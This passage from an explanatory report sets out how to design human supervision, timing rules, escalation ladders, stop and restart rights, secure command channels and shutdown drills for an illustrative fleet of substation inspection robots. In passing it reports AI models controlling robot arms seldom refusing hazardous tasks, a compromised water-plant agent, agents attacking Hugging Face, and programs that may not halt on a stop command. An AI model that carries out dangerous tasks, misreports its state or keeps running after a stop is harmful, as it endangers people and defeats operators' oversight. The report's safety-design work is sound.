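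Taking the robot out of its box would also end the exemption. On a corridor floor, it could trip someone or jam a fire door, even after its battery had run out. Whether it had stopped somewhere safe would depend on who came past, just as the safety of a stopped robotaxi depends on the traffic behind it.

A robot that could replace its own battery would no longer run down. If it could also make new parts or rewrite its software, it might become a machine its designers had never assessed. The designers could try to limit the changes, but they would need a way to check that the limits still held after many repairs.

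Changing the task creates a similar problem. A robot that can safely stir salt water may not be safe stirring a flammable solvent, so someone would have to reassess it before giving it the new job. They would also need a way to send the instruction, which is already part of a control layer. If the robot chose its own tasks, nobody could correct a bad choice before the battery ran out.

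## Designing supervision, monitoring and escalation

Most industrial robots need a human control layer, but people are poor at watching machines that rarely fail. A good design gives people the jobs they have time to do well and leaves the rest to interlocks or periodic checks.

The example here is an invented fleet of 40 inspection robots, two at each of 20 unstaffed electrical substations. The robots drive along gravel paths, use thermal cameras to look for overheating joints, and open cabinet doors with a short arm. Supervisors work in one control room, and technicians can reach any site in about an hour. All the fleet's numbers, including those in the tables, are illustrative, and a real operator would have to measure its own.

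### The timing rule

A person counts as a safeguard against a hazard only if

detection + queue + decision + transmission + stopping < time to harm

Detection time runs from the start of the danger until an alert appears on a supervisor's screen. Queue time is the wait for a free supervisor, and decision time includes working out what is happening. Transmission time is how long the command takes to reach the robot. Stopping time covers whatever action ends the danger, even if that action is driving away. All of these times should reflect a bad day rather than an average one.

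| | Arm nears live equipment | Battery overheats | Diagnoses drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes | 14 days |
| Queue | 20 seconds | 1 minute | 3 days |
| Decision | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 4 days |
| Transmission | 0.3 seconds | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| Stopping or correcting | 0.2 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 7 days |
| Total with a person | 30.6 seconds | 6.5 minutes | 28 days |
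| Time to harm | 0.5 seconds | 10 minutes | 42 days |
| Suitable safeguard | Interlock | Call to a supervisor | Audit |

A human supervisor is too slow to stop a robot arm from getting too close to live equipment. Even a supervisor who was already watching the arm and reacted within a second would need 1.6 seconds to stop it. An interlock can stop it in 0.27 seconds if a laser scanner takes 0.05 seconds to detect the approach, a safety controller takes 0.02 seconds to respond and the brakes take 0.2 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels up to 14 centimetres in that time. Because high voltage can jump across air, the arm must trigger the interlock at least 14 centimetres before it reaches the minimum safe distance. It would be better still to use an arm too short to reach live parts.

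A supervisor has time to deal with an overheating battery, even if the wait in the queue grows from one minute to four and a half. But firefighters half an hour away can't meet the timing rule, so the robot needs a place where its battery can burn without setting fire to anything else.

Drifting diagnoses are harder to notice because no single reading looks alarming. A thermal camera may gradually read lower than it should, or the software may begin to miss one kind of hot joint. So every two weeks, a technician measures a sample of joints with a handheld camera, and an engineer compares the results with the robots' reports. If the audits were 30 days apart, the total would rise to 44 days, which is too long.

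The sample also has to be large enough. If the software has started missing one hot joint in ten, checking its results on 30 joints known to be hot gives a 1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96% chance of finding at least one miss.

### Monitoring outside the planner

A robot's planner can report its position and health, but a faulty planner may report that everything is fine. Each robot therefore has a separate safety controller with its own power supply and radio. Together with sensors at the substation, it monitors:

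- the distance from the arm to live equipment
- the temperature of the battery
- heat in the charging bay, with a sensor wired to the substation's existing alarm line
- whether the gate is open and whether anyone is inside the fence
- the regular signal from the control room
- the thermal camera's reading of a heated test plate, which has its own thermometer

Each item needs a response as well as a sensor, and the camera at Andover had no response tied to it. Engineers also have to check what supposedly separate parts share, as the broken wire at Kanazawa showed.

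Some evidence suggests that a planner's refusals of dangerous instructions are a weak substitute for an interlock. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, describes a test called RoboHarm, in which researchers gave three AI models control of real robot arms and five deliberately hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to do the harmful thing, so the test doesn't give a rate of injuries.

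The safety controller also limits what each robot may do. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, gives the example of an AI agent at a water treatment plant. The agent's permission should specify the range of reservoir levels and the maximum pressure, and the agent should escalate anything outside those limits. A broad permission to "manage water systems" could let a compromised agent raise chlorine to toxic levels. The substation robots may drive on marked paths, take measurements and open listed cabinets. They may not operate switches that control the power supply, even if a supervisor instructs them to by mistake.

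### How many alarms a person can handle

Two guides for process plants, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British EEMUA 191, give similar limits on alarm rates for one operator. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes is likely to be acceptable, and about two in that time is the most a person can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. Someone supervising robots may cope with fewer, because each alarm can come from a different substation and the supervisor has to work out the situation there before responding.

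If a supervisor can manage one alarm every ten minutes, a fleet of 40 robots can send at most six an hour, so each robot can send one every 6 hours and 40 minutes on average. If each robot sent one every two hours, the supervisor would get 20 an hour, more than three times the manageable rate.

The simplest way to reduce the number of alarms is to send one only when a person has to do something. A robot that has cleaned its own lens can just log that. The software should also combine alarms with a shared cause, so that a storm splashing mud on ten cameras produces one message. But it must not combine alarms for a muddy lens and an overheating battery merely because both come from the same robot.

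Alarms work better than having someone watch 40 video feeds. A supervisor who spends five seconds on each feed takes 200 seconds to check them all, so a fault that begins just after the supervisor looks away goes unseen for about 195 seconds, even if the supervisor never loses concentration.

*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes a tool that records where an operator looks while two robots work, then helps the operator explain what drew their attention. Attention patterns varied between people, so a screen that suits one supervisor may distract another. A test with two robots provides limited evidence about supervising a fleet of 40, but it still makes sense to dim the other feeds when one robot has an urgent alarm.

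### The escalation ladder

Every step in the ladder has a time limit and a default action that takes effect if nobody answers in time. The table shows what happens after a robot's safety controller has spent one minute confirming that the battery is overheating.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Default when time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot disconnects its charger and checks whether the battery cools | 1 minute | Alert the duty supervisor |
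| 2 | The duty supervisor | 3 minutes | Alert the backup supervisor as well |
| 3 | The backup supervisor | 2 minutes | Call the fire service, and drive to an open gravel pad if the scanners show a clear path |
| 4 | Firefighters and a technician | About an hour | Keep both robots and their chargers off |

If nobody answers, the robot starts towards the pad seven minutes after the battery began to overheat and arrives a minute and a half later. That leaves a minute and a half before the ten minutes are up. The robot waits for an answer because a supervisor may know something it can't detect, such as that a technician has put a gas cylinder on the pad. If the path isn't clear, it stays in its charging bay, which has fire-resistant walls and stands well away from the transformers.

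Other problems need different time limits. A robot with its wheels stuck in gravel can try for ten minutes to free itself, wait until the end of the shift for a supervisor and then wait a week for a technician. Its default at every step is to stay where it is with the brakes on.

How long a robot should keep trying before it requests help depends partly on its supervisors. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could help the robot once per tunnel by marking a point for it to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much of the tunnel the robot explored afterwards.

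The 11 novices intervened earlier than the other participants, and their help did not significantly improve the robot's performance compared with working alone. Help from participants with intermediate or substantial experience did improve it. In one tunnel, however, the robot did better without human help.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as experienced participants (6.8), while the intermediate group averaged only 4.2. These averages come from just 19 people, and only five participants in the study were experienced.

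Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to request help. That supports an escalation procedure in which the robot asks for help first, after a set time. It also supports choosing supervisors by their performance in a simulator rather than their confidence. But Jiang and colleagues measured how much ground the robot covered, and when someone could get hurt, intervening early may be right even if it wastes some of the robot's time.

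### Who may stop, restart or redirect a robot

Stopping a robot should be easier than starting it, because an unnecessary stop at a substation usually costs only a delayed inspection.

| Action | Who may do it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a robot | Anyone on site, or any supervisor | None |
| Resume after a routine pause | A supervisor | Cameras show a clear area, and the protective devices work |
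| Restart after an emergency stop | A technician on site | The technician has looked around the robot and resets it by hand |
| Change a route or task | A supervisor | The new task is on the approved list |
| Change a safety limit | Two engineers together | They have tested the change and use a physical key on site |

The strict rule for restarts protects anyone the cameras miss. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* describes the danger of restarting a machine remotely while a worker is in a blind spot, and presents a manual reset as the solution. The article draws on a company that sells such a product, but the precaution is still sound. The drawback is that a mistaken emergency stop keeps the robot idle until a technician arrives.

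People's role also changes with the task. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sets out four modes of human oversight for robots in critical infrastructure. People are out of the loop when they would be too slow to act, as with the arm's interlock. They are on the loop for routine work, such as an inspection round, and in the loop for actions with serious consequences, such as opening a cabinet next to live equipment. In the fourth mode, "human-in-command", people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds. For example, grid engineers would decide which substations the robots inspect first after a major storm.

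Sharma and Pursiainen expect a system to switch between these modes or use several at once, which fits the substation fleet well. Their paper is a conceptual proposal and doesn't test whether operators can make those switches. The ICRC expects a person on the loop to maintain continuous awareness, but one supervisor can't do that for 40 robots, so supervising routine work here mostly means answering alarms.

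Software can help one person redirect a large fleet. In *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), one operator directed 80 simulated robots, which finished 32 tasks made up of 482 subtasks in about three minutes. The operator could add a mission, cancel one, change its priority or deadline, or reassign robots. The software revised the plan 12 times, taking at most 0.87 seconds each time. When two requests needed the same robots, it reported the conflict and the operator chose between them.

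None of HECTOR's four requests is an emergency stop, and the planner normally lets a task finish once it has begun. The substation fleet would therefore still need its stop path outside the planner. Fast planning also shortens only a small part of the time covered by the timing rule, since a supervisor may need two minutes to understand the problem. Wang and colleagues compared HECTOR with other planners on response time, planning time, use of robots and success rate. These criteria don't measure the operator's workload, so the result is much better evidence of how much the software can handle than of how much a person can.

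### When a robot loses its permission or its link

A supervisor may withdraw a robot's permission while it is working, for instance because a repair crew needs the area. The robot then no longer has the authority to continue, even if it is working properly and its task is safe. But if it freezes with a cabinet door open, it leaves live equipment exposed to rain and in the crew's way.

*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends approved exit states, which specify in advance how a robot should end each activity when it loses authorisation. Existing standards for packaging machines and batch processes may define some of these exits, but engineers should check that every activity has one. For the substation robots, the list could begin as follows.

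| Activity | Approved exit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a path | Stop and hold the brakes | 2 seconds |
| Crossing the access road | Finish crossing, then stop | 15 seconds |
| Holding a cabinet door open | Withdraw the arm, close the door, then stop | 30 seconds |
| Charging | Disconnect the charger and stay | 2 seconds |

The exit is the robot's last permitted action, and the software deletes any tasks still waiting. If the robot can't complete the exit within the limit, it stops where it is and alerts a supervisor. An emergency stop overrides the exit at any point. For example, if the robot is closing a door and is about to trap someone's hand, it must stop closing the door.

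Gill-Lakhowal also recommends recording who approved each exit, how quickly the withdrawal reached the moving parts and what authority the robot had throughout. These records would help investigators tell a slow connection from a badly chosen exit.

*Beyond the Collision*, an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, favours slowing, rerouting or pausing a humanoid robot over an automatic emergency stop, since the robot may be unstable when it stops. These gentler responses are useful as long as the emergency stop remains available.

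When a robot loses its link to the control room, a watchdog timer triggers the same exit after two seconds. The robot then tries a backup radio. If the link is still down after ten minutes, the robot drives slowly to its charging bay, provided its scanners work and show a clear path. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation bans running without an active supervisory function, which might rule out even that short drive. The robot would then have to wait where it stopped.

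A fault in the control room's server could disconnect all 40 robots at once, as may have happened to Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan. These robots can stay in their bays for a day without endangering anyone, and the heat sensors can still raise an alarm through the substations' own lines. When the server recovers, the robots reconnect at random times over ten minutes so that their messages don't overload it.

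### Access for repair and fire crews

People at the substation must be able to stop a robot without calling anyone or knowing how it works. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes how Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over a safety fence in 1981 to fix a robot arm, which crushed him to death. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues didn't know this and couldn't help him until someone managed to turn the robot off.

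At each substation, a large switch outside the gate therefore stops both robots and disconnects their chargers. A sign beside it explains what the switch does in one sentence, with a picture. Opening the gate also makes the robots take their approved exits and stop. The robots' scanners must also detect people, because anyone who climbs the fence, as Urada did, bypasses the gate.

A technician can release a stopped robot's brakes with a lever and push it out of the way. Before working inside the robot, the technician disconnects the battery by removing a plug and keeps the plug until the work is done, so nobody in the control room can reconnect the battery.

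The local fire service visits before the robots start work. Firefighters need to know where the batteries are, how to reach the charging bays and whom to call to confirm that the electrical equipment is no longer live. They also need a way in if the electronic lock fails. Andover's fire service had raised concerns during construction, so the visit is useful only if the company has to fix the problems the firefighters find.

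Technicians who work alone also need protection. Hackaday reports that after a transfer vehicle killed Robert Williams at a Ford factory in Michigan in 1979, nobody found his body for half an hour. A technician working alone at a substation carries an alarm that calls the control room if they stop moving for a minute.

### Protecting the control channel

The link that lets supervisors help a robot could also let an attacker control it. The new version of ISO 10218 covers this risk for industrial robots. SGS, a testing and certification company, reports that its assessment of a robot arm under the standard covered access control, secure communication, protection of settings, ports and software updates. A certificate shows the arm met those requirements when SGS tested it, but the company that installs the arm still has to manage passwords and networks.

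In the substation fleet, every command carries a digital signature, a number and an expiry time. The signature shows who sent the command, and the number and expiry time prevent an attacker from recording a valid command and resending it later. Each supervisor has a separate account, and no account can restart robots at more than one site at a time. The interlocks accept new settings only from someone on site with a physical key, so an attacker who takes over the control room can't move an arm into live equipment.

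An attacker could send false stop commands instead. Stopping a tunnel's smoke fans this way would be serious, but stopping the inspection robots is tolerable because the grid can run for several days without inspections. The separate stop path therefore accepts commands from more places than the planner does. Supervisors still need an alarm for repeated stops, in case someone is trying to disable the robots before breaking into a substation.

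A stop command may also not be enough to halt a compromised program. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between AI agents and the computers running their models. If the fleet's planner runs on a remote server, the control room should be able to disconnect it while keeping the safety controllers' radio link.

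Mistakes by authorised staff can do as much damage as an attack, as the faulty update to Mars Global Surveyor showed. New software goes to one robot first and to the rest a week later, if the first has had no trouble. The two robots at a site never get an update on the same day, so one should still be working if the update fails.

### Staffing for a storm

On a normal day, one supervisor has enough time, because six alarms an hour at four minutes each take 24 minutes. But a storm could cut the power at ten substations, and all 20 robots there might need help at once. One supervisor would then need 80 minutes. Four supervisors would need 20 minutes, which is still too long if a battery is overheating. Waymo had a similar problem during the San Francisco blackout.

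Reducing the number of separate decisions helps more than adding staff. A supervisor can send one command that keeps every robot at the affected sites in its bay. If this takes four minutes and two robots then need another eight minutes of individual attention, the whole job takes 12 minutes. The supervisor handles battery alarms before sending the group command.

Staffing one supervisor's seat around the clock is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so the seat needs 168/35 = 4.8 people working 35 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness. With a backup seat, the company would need about ten people for 40 robots.

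Supervisors on call at home would be a better backup than the grid's existing control room, provided they can connect within the two minutes that the escalation ladder allows. Using the control room could save the company money, but a storm that stops the robots also damages power lines, so the grid's staff would be busiest when the robots needed them. If the on-call supervisors can't connect in time, the design has to rely on the robot's default action.

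Technicians are a tighter limit. If two technicians work separately and spend an hour at each site, they need five hours to visit ten substations. This is acceptable because the robots can wait for a day, but a longer storm could delay the visits beyond that if it blocks roads.

### Drills

A stop button is useful only if it stops everything the robot has started. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for AI agents on broadband networks. Staff give an agent several harmless simulated changes to make and withdraw its permission halfway through. They then check independently whether the waiting actions stopped, the login stopped working and any tasks passed to other programs ended. Gill-Lakhowal recommends much the same test for robots, withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the result with the approved exit.

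Testing robots one at a time could miss problems that arise in a group. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for drills with agents working together. It cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by software agents that were supposed to work separately. At a substation, one robot might continue a task that its stopped partner had passed to it. The drill should stop both robots and check that neither has left work for the other.

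After 20 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 drills without a failure. If each of the 40 robots runs one automatic drill a week, the fleet will complete that many in eight weeks. The calculation assumes that the drills resemble real use, so some should take place in rain, at night and with a poor radio signal.

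People need drills too. Twice a year, supervisors work through a simulated storm with more alarms than they can answer, while technicians and firefighters practise stopping a robot at the gate. Someone who has never visited the site should also try to stop one using only the sign, because Urada's colleagues did not know how to stop the robot either.

### What the design costs

False alarms may be the most persistent problem. Suppose each battery sensor raises a false alarm on 1% of days. A fleet of 40 robots would then have 146 false alarms a year and perhaps one real fire risk, and supervisors may stop taking the alarms seriously. Requiring a second kind of sensor to agree would cut the number of false alarms to about 1.5 a year if the sensors' errors are independent. But if each sensor detects 99% of real faults, the pair would detect only 98%, so the company would give up some safety to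 have fewer interruptions.

The design also reduces the robots' output. If each robot works eight hours a day, loses its link five times and pauses for three minutes each time, the fleet loses ten hours of work a day, or about 3% of the total. Lengthening the watchdog's two-second limit would prevent many of these pauses, but it would also let a robot keep driving for longer while nobody could stop it remotely.

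Every means of intervention adds a way for someone to make a mistake. The group command is useful in a storm, but one wrong click could affect 20 substations. The company can limit the damage by allowing group commands only to pause robots or keep them in their bays. Supervisors would then have to restart the robots site by site, which could take most of a morning.
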